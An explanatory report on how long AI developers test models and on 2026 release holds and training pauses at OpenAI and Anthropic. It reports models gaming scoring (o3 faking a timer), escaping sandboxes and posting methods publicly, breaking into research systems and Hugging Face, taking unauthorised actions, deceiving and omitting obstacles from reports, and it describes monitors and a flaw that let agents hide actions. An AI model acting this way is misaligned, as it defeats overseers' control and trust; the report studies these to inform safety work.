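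US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) described their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 as preliminary and partial. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. Every period in the table with a definite length in days or working days falls within that limit. Testers could almost always use more time, so their complaints alone don't prove that a schedule was unreasonable. Apollo's case is stronger evidence because Apollo didn't produce an assessment.

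### How fast could testing be?

Developers can speed up some tests more than others. The minimum times here are rough estimates that assume the developer has prepared as much as possible before the model is ready.

| Kind of test | Likely minimum | What more money or computing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Hours to a few days | Run many attempts at once |
| Finding the most a model can do | Days with existing methods, about a month with new ones | Try several methods at once |
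| Human trials | As long as the task the trial studies | Add participants, but not make the task quicker |
| Repeating tests on the final version | A few days if the results match | Rerun the automated tests at once |

Automated tests benefit most from extra computing power. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it gave the model 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. If each attempt took two hours, one copy of the model would need over four months to make 1,600 attempts. With 1,600 copies running at once, those attempts would take two hours.

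But somebody still has to check the results. In one of METR's tests, o3 was supposed to make some software run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by making the timer record an impossibly short time. An automated test would have scored these attempts as excellent. OpenAI uses a second program to flag possible cheating in some of its biology tests, and its staff review every flagged case.

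Testers also need to find out how much a model can do with the right tools and instructions, because a poor score may only mean that they set the test up badly. They see where the model fails, change its tools and try again. Extra staff and chips let them try several ideas at once, but each idea still takes a few rounds. Better access can save some time. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers need fewer attempts to get a reliable result if the developer shows them the probabilities behind a model's answers.

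Human trials are the hardest to shorten. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without, and researchers measure the difference. Suppose participants need four weeks to do a laboratory procedure. A developer can recruit everyone early and even test the unaided group early, but the aided group can't start until it has a model to use. If the developer then changes the model substantially, it may need to repeat the aided group's four weeks.

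Developers often use quicker substitutes. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that would answer any request, then judge how much it would help a novice. This avoids waiting for a novice to finish a laboratory project, but the result is an opinion about what novices could do. OpenAI also compares models' scores on a written test with scientists' scores, which it can collect once and reuse for later models.

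Most of these tests can run at the same time, so the minimum time for the whole set is closer to the time the longest test takes than to the total for all of them. Repeat tests on the final version are the exception because they have to come last. OpenAI's week of testing GPT-4o was probably close to the minimum for tests that the team had rehearsed and that found nothing unexpected.

### The three-week delay to gpt-oss

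OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in the week of 14 July 2025. Anyone would be able to download, run and modify it. Just before that week, Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and said OpenAI didn't know how long this would take (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

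The delay was therefore about three weeks. This is one of the clearest measurements of any safety hold, because OpenAI had announced roughly when it planned to release the model. The launch could have slipped for another reason anyway, and OpenAI may also have used the extra time to improve the product.

The main tests measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become after someone deliberately modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

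The researchers compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its "High" risk level. High in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. The hacking version also scored below o3, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Additional methods for improving the hacking version's performance raised its scores by at most four percentage points.

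Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might do better with more training data or more elaborate tools. They also tested a near-final version instead of the one OpenAI released, though they said the two had similar abilities.

Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the methods. Few of them had the equipment to repeat such expensive training, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). On their advice, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory instructions and a new test using procedures that weren't on the internet. It rejected a proposal to rerun all the evaluations with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little benefit.

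The tests probably took longer than the delay, with some of the work already under way when Altman announced it. SecureBio, for example, had already found that the modified gpt-oss generally performed better than DeepSeek's R1 on biological tasks before two more open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out.

OpenAI itself then compared gpt-oss with the two newer models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), those models had become good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. Competitors' progress thus strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although the model had not become any less capable. Small increases in capability can add up, as with GPT-2's staged release, and Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

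### More efficient or more rushed?

OpenAI's explanation is partly right. Automated tests can finish in hours what would take people weeks, and a company can reuse the questions, software and expert scores it prepared for an earlier model. Barnes credited METR's more meaningful tests of GPT-5 to better evaluation methods as well as more access.

Automation doesn't explain why developers gave outside testers so little time for work that couldn't be automated. Apollo needed to invent experiments for Claude Opus 4.6, so faster software for running old tests wouldn't have helped much. According to miclchen's list, Anthropic acknowledged that testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged on "fairly short notice". OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before anyone knew the test results, so testers had to fit their work into the time that remained.

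Competition is a likely reason for these schedules. Investing.com's account of the Financial Times report linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's effort to keep its competitive edge. Developers seem to have used much of the time that automation saved to release models sooner rather than to test more thoroughly. The outside testers' schedules can't show how far this went inside the companies, because the companies' own tests often start much earlier and run during training.

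OpenAI was still willing to wait when a mistake would be hard to undo. It postponed the release of gpt-oss, which it couldn't withdraw after launch as it could GPT-4o. Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave "This one can't be deprecated" as a reason for holding the model to a higher standard.

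## What happened in the four months that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The public never got Mythos Preview itself, but about three and a half months later, on 9 June, it got Claude Fable 5, a newer model of similar ability. The tests that led to the hold can account for at most the first six weeks of that time. After that, Anthropic worked on filters against misuse while selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find faults in their software.

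### What Anthropic had in February

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "first had Mythos-class models in February" (models about as capable as Mythos Preview) and did not make them generally available until June. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's conduct, and he listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the company. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) dates the reply to 21 October 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it on his site, thezvi.

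Reports differ on the significance of February. The Russian technology site iXBT wrote in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* that Anthropic had planned to release Mythos that month. Amodei's reply mentions no such plan, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview makes one unlikely, because staff got the "first early version" on 24 February and a February launch would have left four days to finish the model.

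February doesn't mark the end of training either, since Anthropic replaced that early version before settling on a final one. Amodei gave no date for the end of pretraining, so his account doesn't show how much time passed between training and release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gave staff an early version | Staff |
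| By about mid-March | Some partners began using the model | Staff and some partners |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the partner programme | Staff and about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations | The same, plus new partners once they met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 | The public, but not for hacking or some biology |

The hold lasted 15 weeks if it began on 24 February, or nine weeks if it began with the April announcement. The four-month figure in headlines comes from counting February to June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the wait at less than three months, apparently counting from April. Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March, before the announcement.

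### Six weeks of tests

Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a type of review it had never held before. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test of an early version that shows why Anthropic was worried. Researchers asked the model to try to break out of a sealed test environment and send a message to their colleague Sam Bowman. The model emailed him and, without being asked, also posted details of its method on public websites.

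Anthropic started using the model after one day, before it had finished assessing it. The company later acknowledged finding oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

Tests that involve people took longer. Anthropic ran its biology trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because it couldn't fit them in at the end. It then compared the two versions' automated test scores to check that their abilities were similar. This let the slowest tests run while training continued, although it gave less certainty than repeating them on the final version would have.

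Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity results. A vulnerability is a software fault that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and woke up to a complete exploit.

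Anthropic published its results on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model. The testing that persuaded the company to hold the model back was done by then, so it doesn't explain the next nine weeks, although Anthropic also had to test the newer model before June.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the hold. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low and withheld the model anyway, largely because of its hacking ability. The policy therefore gave no test for ending the hold. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme, said the company first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but did not specify how well they had to work. This only partly answered Londoño's complaint that nobody knows what would make such models safe enough to release.

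### What the British institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, and its results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. In April the institute reported that the model had solved 73% of its expert-level challenges, far more than earlier models.

The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in an update on 22 May that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the institute's ranges. One range simulates a company's network. The harder one, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

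Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models quotes the institute's June results for early versions of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview, but did not finish Cooling Tower. Neither model could finish a new range that added basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine. The best attempts stopped at step 21 of 23.

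The institute concluded from these results that both models could attack small company networks with weak security once they were inside. That is a narrower danger than the one Anthropic described in April, when it warned of possibly severe consequences for economies and national security. But the institute measured whether a model could cross a network with planted weaknesses, while Anthropic was mainly worried about the model finding new faults in software that billions of people use.

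### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a model this good. Its partner programme, Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

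By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 faults, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not give the total number of the ten thousand that the partners had fixed.

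Anthropic published fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only faults that the model or the people who checked its work rated high or critical in severity.

| What had happened by 22 May | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a fault | 6,202 |
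| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They found that the fault was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

(The 530 include some faults that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive reports directly.)

Maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious faults they knew about, and a smaller share of all reported faults. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a count of 1,596 faults reported across 281 projects, 97 of which had been fixed as far as Anthropic knew.

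Anthropic said the numbers were low partly because many reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a fault without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Serious faults took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. With more computing power, Anthropic would have found more faults, but maintainers would not have fixed them any sooner.

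The hold ended before defenders had finished this work. By convention, people who find a vulnerability give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. For a vulnerability reported on 7 April, that period ran until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic would have held the model longer if it had been waiting for defenders to finish.

The defenders' head start continued after the launch because Anthropic blocked the use of Fable 5 for hacking. Its length then depended on how soon another developer released a comparable model. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. In October, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. By then, partners who had started in mid-March had had a head start of about seven months, roughly twice the length of the hold.

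Some of the repairs didn't depend on Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could work faster than open-source volunteers because they were fixing their own code. Mythos Preview did find faults that weaker models missed, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

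### The filters that ended the hold

In April Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on an Opus model first, so that any mistakes would matter less. On 22 May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated on 2 June that the company had not yet developed them. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, saying that months of improvement had made the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

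Anthropic is unlikely to have built the safeguards in that week. The two statements probably describe different safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic was writing about giving everyone Mythos-level abilities, which would require safeguards that stop attackers without blocking defenders. Fable 5's safeguards don't have to distinguish attackers from defenders as carefully, because they also block work that could serve either side. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes this distinction in its headline.

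The safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the activity inside the model, screens every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model. The results from both determine whether the request is blocked. If it is, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 on most services. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

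In one test, Fable 5 tried to build exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders, who spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (one method that would get past the safeguards in general) and found none, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Anthropic called the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

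Anthropic ended the hold because it trusted its filters, although the underlying model was no safer. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts on another Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made that judgment itself. The UK institute and other outsiders tested the safeguards, but the company had published no score that they had to reach. A second set of company rules, its Frontier Compliance Framework, placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two categories of cyber risk, and Anthropic described the extra filters as its own choice. (The US government later ordered the company to suspend access to both models.)

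A filter that blocks nearly all hacking is easier to build than one that can tell defenders from attackers, so Anthropic might have been able to release something like Fable 5 sooner. It has not said in its posts about Glasswing when it first had a filter that worked this well. Making exceptions for defenders took longer. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to have less of their work blocked. It still withholds the model's hacking ability from everyone else, much as OpenAI launched Sora but restricted videos of people to a small group of users.

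### What the wait cost

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. As with his accounts of the first Claude, he had an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He doesn't say whether holding back Mythos was one of those.

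Some evidence supports the lead. In June the UK institute still ranked both Mythos models higher on expert-level hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. In the Chrome test, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview achieved 69% of the possible steps towards a full attack and GPT-5.5 achieved 34%. So Anthropic gave up only part of its lead, at least in hacking. These tests don't measure how far ahead it was in the ordinary office and programming work that most customers pay for.

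Anthropic also kept many of the model's benefits during the hold. Its staff could use the model from February, including to help develop later models. Its partners also had access, and once their free use ran out they were to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. But partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, so their payments were no substitute for general sales.

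A shortage of computing power may have kept the model from the public for some of that time even without safety concerns, as it may have with Sora. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* described how expensive the model was, and the models that replaced it in June cost less than half as much to use. But high prices are only indirect evidence of a shortage. Even with a shortage, Anthropic could have sold limited access to those willing to pay, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

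If computing power was no obstacle, the hold delayed public access to this level of ability by between 9 and 12 weeks. The delay was 12 weeks if the version partners had in mid-March was ready for general sale, and 9 weeks if the model was ready only when Anthropic announced it. A delay of the full 15 weeks assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have launched the first version its staff used.

During those weeks the public had Opus 4.6 and then its successors, 4.7 and 4.8. The benefits people missed included better help with science and office work unrelated to hacking. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

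Anthropic released the restricted and general versions of its next model of this class together on 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It already had a set of filters to start from. In April, Understanding AI had raised the concern that companies might begin routinely keeping their best models for themselves, but that did not happen with this model.

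## What did OpenAI and Anthropic pause in the second half of 2026, and for how long?

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in the second half of 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from 20 September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and later postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. In the earlier cases, developers usually withheld a model from the public while their own staff kept using it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In the later cases, the two companies also paused some training and restricted their own use of models.

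Keeping a model private can stop criminals from using it, but it doesn't stop the model itself from breaking into other people's systems during training or testing. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic found that Claude models had also taken unauthorised actions in tests.

OpenAI mostly paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so pausing it can lengthen the gap between training and release. Anthropic's postponement came before pretraining, and so before that gap began.

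| What stopped | When in 2026 | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | From about 20 July | 2 weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At most 5½ weeks | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Repairs to flaws that test agents found, and tighter internet limits |
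| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Never released | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Summer | Several weeks | Security improvements |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of some new Anthropic models | Announced 30 November | Not known | Better filters against misuse |

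### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It gave no start date, but if the pause began on 20 July, it ended around 3 August.

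Much of the work stayed paused for longer. OpenAI soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case whether each piece of work could safely resume. Programs that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet.

OpenAI also required new monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring works in stages, like Anthropic's filters for Fable 5, with small detectors passing anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

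Monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses, though OpenAI said the figure varies a lot. If OpenAI had no spare chips, a job that used to take 10 days would take about 12. The length of the pause doesn't include any such continuing slowdown.

On 18 August many workloads were still waiting to move to the new systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads the company's alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the cost of delayed research.

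OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August so that it could first use smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It described the kinds of safeguards it required but gave no score that the smaller runs had to reach. The large run was for future versions of the Astra model, so the delay did not affect the first version.

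### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's policy had not required it to hold back Mythos Preview.

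Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically over hacking concerns. Anthropic had held back the release of Mythos Preview for similar reasons, but not its development.

Further tests strengthened the original concern. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself.

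In OpenAI's test of attempts to get around the hacking restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, which copied the conditions of the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise.

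OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's for Mythos.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown, but how long safety work delayed the release is uncertain because OpenAI hadn't given even a rough launch date beforehand, as it had for gpt-oss. The delay was at most 45 days, since the new precautions began on 20 July, and it may have been much shorter.

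### Eleven days in September

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

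OpenAI was still running some models, using teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

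Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days spent mostly searching for weaknesses and then fixing them. The length of the pause therefore depended on how many flaws the agents found and how hard they were to fix. Automated attackers could speed up the search, but OpenAI still decided whether the systems were safe enough.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, had reported on a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, conducted earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

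### The Astra model that OpenAI never released

On 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

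The Associated Press described OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described it as a cancellation. "Cancellation" turned out to be more accurate, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

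If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. In the meantime they had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model whose prices OpenAI kept for its successor, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and cost less than a third as much to run. That gives some idea of what they were missing, although GPT-6.1 Astra might have been less of an improvement.

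It's harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), the newer model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Jain had said that honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the shelved model, but OpenAI would need to publish scores for both to show it.

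### Anthropic's summer

Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company said in a post on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

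Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, so some teams could return before others. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Fortune (2026) reported that it built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Engineers had begun moving to security work in April, so the wider slowdown in product development can't be dated from the training pause alone.

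### A training run moved to January

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had made a longer delay. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its progress by January wasn't satisfactory.

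Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also reviewed its training data and environments, and began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

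Investors may have known about the delay a month earlier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, the company said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This is presumably the same delay. If so, Anthropic chose it before the month in which pretraining was originally due to start. The two descriptions of its length are compatible, since moving the start from 20 November to 1 January, for example, would be a six-week delay.

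Starting pretraining six weeks late could delay the model's release by more or less than six weeks. The delay could be shorter because some of the security work might otherwise have held up a later stage, and the smaller projects might produce a better training method. But Anthropic has also moved researchers off capabilities work, which could slow the model's development even after pretraining begins.

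Anthropic also paused the general release of some new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It separately restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both restrictions, but treats the six weeks, which apply to pretraining, as a delay to the model's release. In the quoted remarks, Amodei doesn't say how long the release pause will last or what score the filters must reach.

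No published rule appears to have required Anthropic to delay pretraining. In February, the company had dropped its pledge to stop training if a model became too capable for its safety measures. Semafor reported that an executive had questioned whether it made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In November, Anthropic still accepted a limited delay, but kept the right to decide when it would end.

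### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also announced an experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. During that time, the company can use the model for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

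The wait gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. It doesn't require Anthropic to delay the model's public release or stop capability research, since staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make that research 10% faster, waiting 14 days to use it would set staff back just over a day, because with it they could have done the same work in a little under 13 days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose a week.

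Anthropic therefore loses more time as its models get better at AI research, which is also when Amodei thinks a speed limit is most needed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was a large part of the reason. Even so, 14 days is less than three weeks, which Charnock and colleagues say is usually too short for outside evaluators to design new tests.

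### Google's restricted launch

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, Business Today reported in October. Google was the third of these companies to limit who could use a new frontier model that autumn. Companies can also restrict a launch because they are short of computing power, so the restriction alone doesn't show that Google was holding the model back for safety.

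Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay weakens its competitive position more if other companies keep releasing models.

### Who can check the dates?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's pretraining delay because they never saw the original November date and won't see when the run begins. Anthropic is also the only one who decides when its safety work is finished. OpenAI's pauses are similarly hard to verify, because the company set the conditions for restarting and announced the October restart only afterwards.

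The prospectus is some evidence for Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But "more than a month" is much less precise than a start and end date.

To address the wider problem of trust, Anthropic has brought in independent evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company with what it calls "employee-like access". They could in principle compare dated plans with computing records to see which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't assign anyone in his essay to check the 14-day rule. Mowshowitz says on thezvi that both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

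### Are the pauses long enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would postpone that point by only 84 days. Anthropic can keep using its previous model during the wait, which supports his view that this estimate is generous.

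Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. A two-week wait could prevent a disaster if researchers can find and correct a dangerous fault in that time, but it mostly postpones the danger if they don't know how to make such systems safe.

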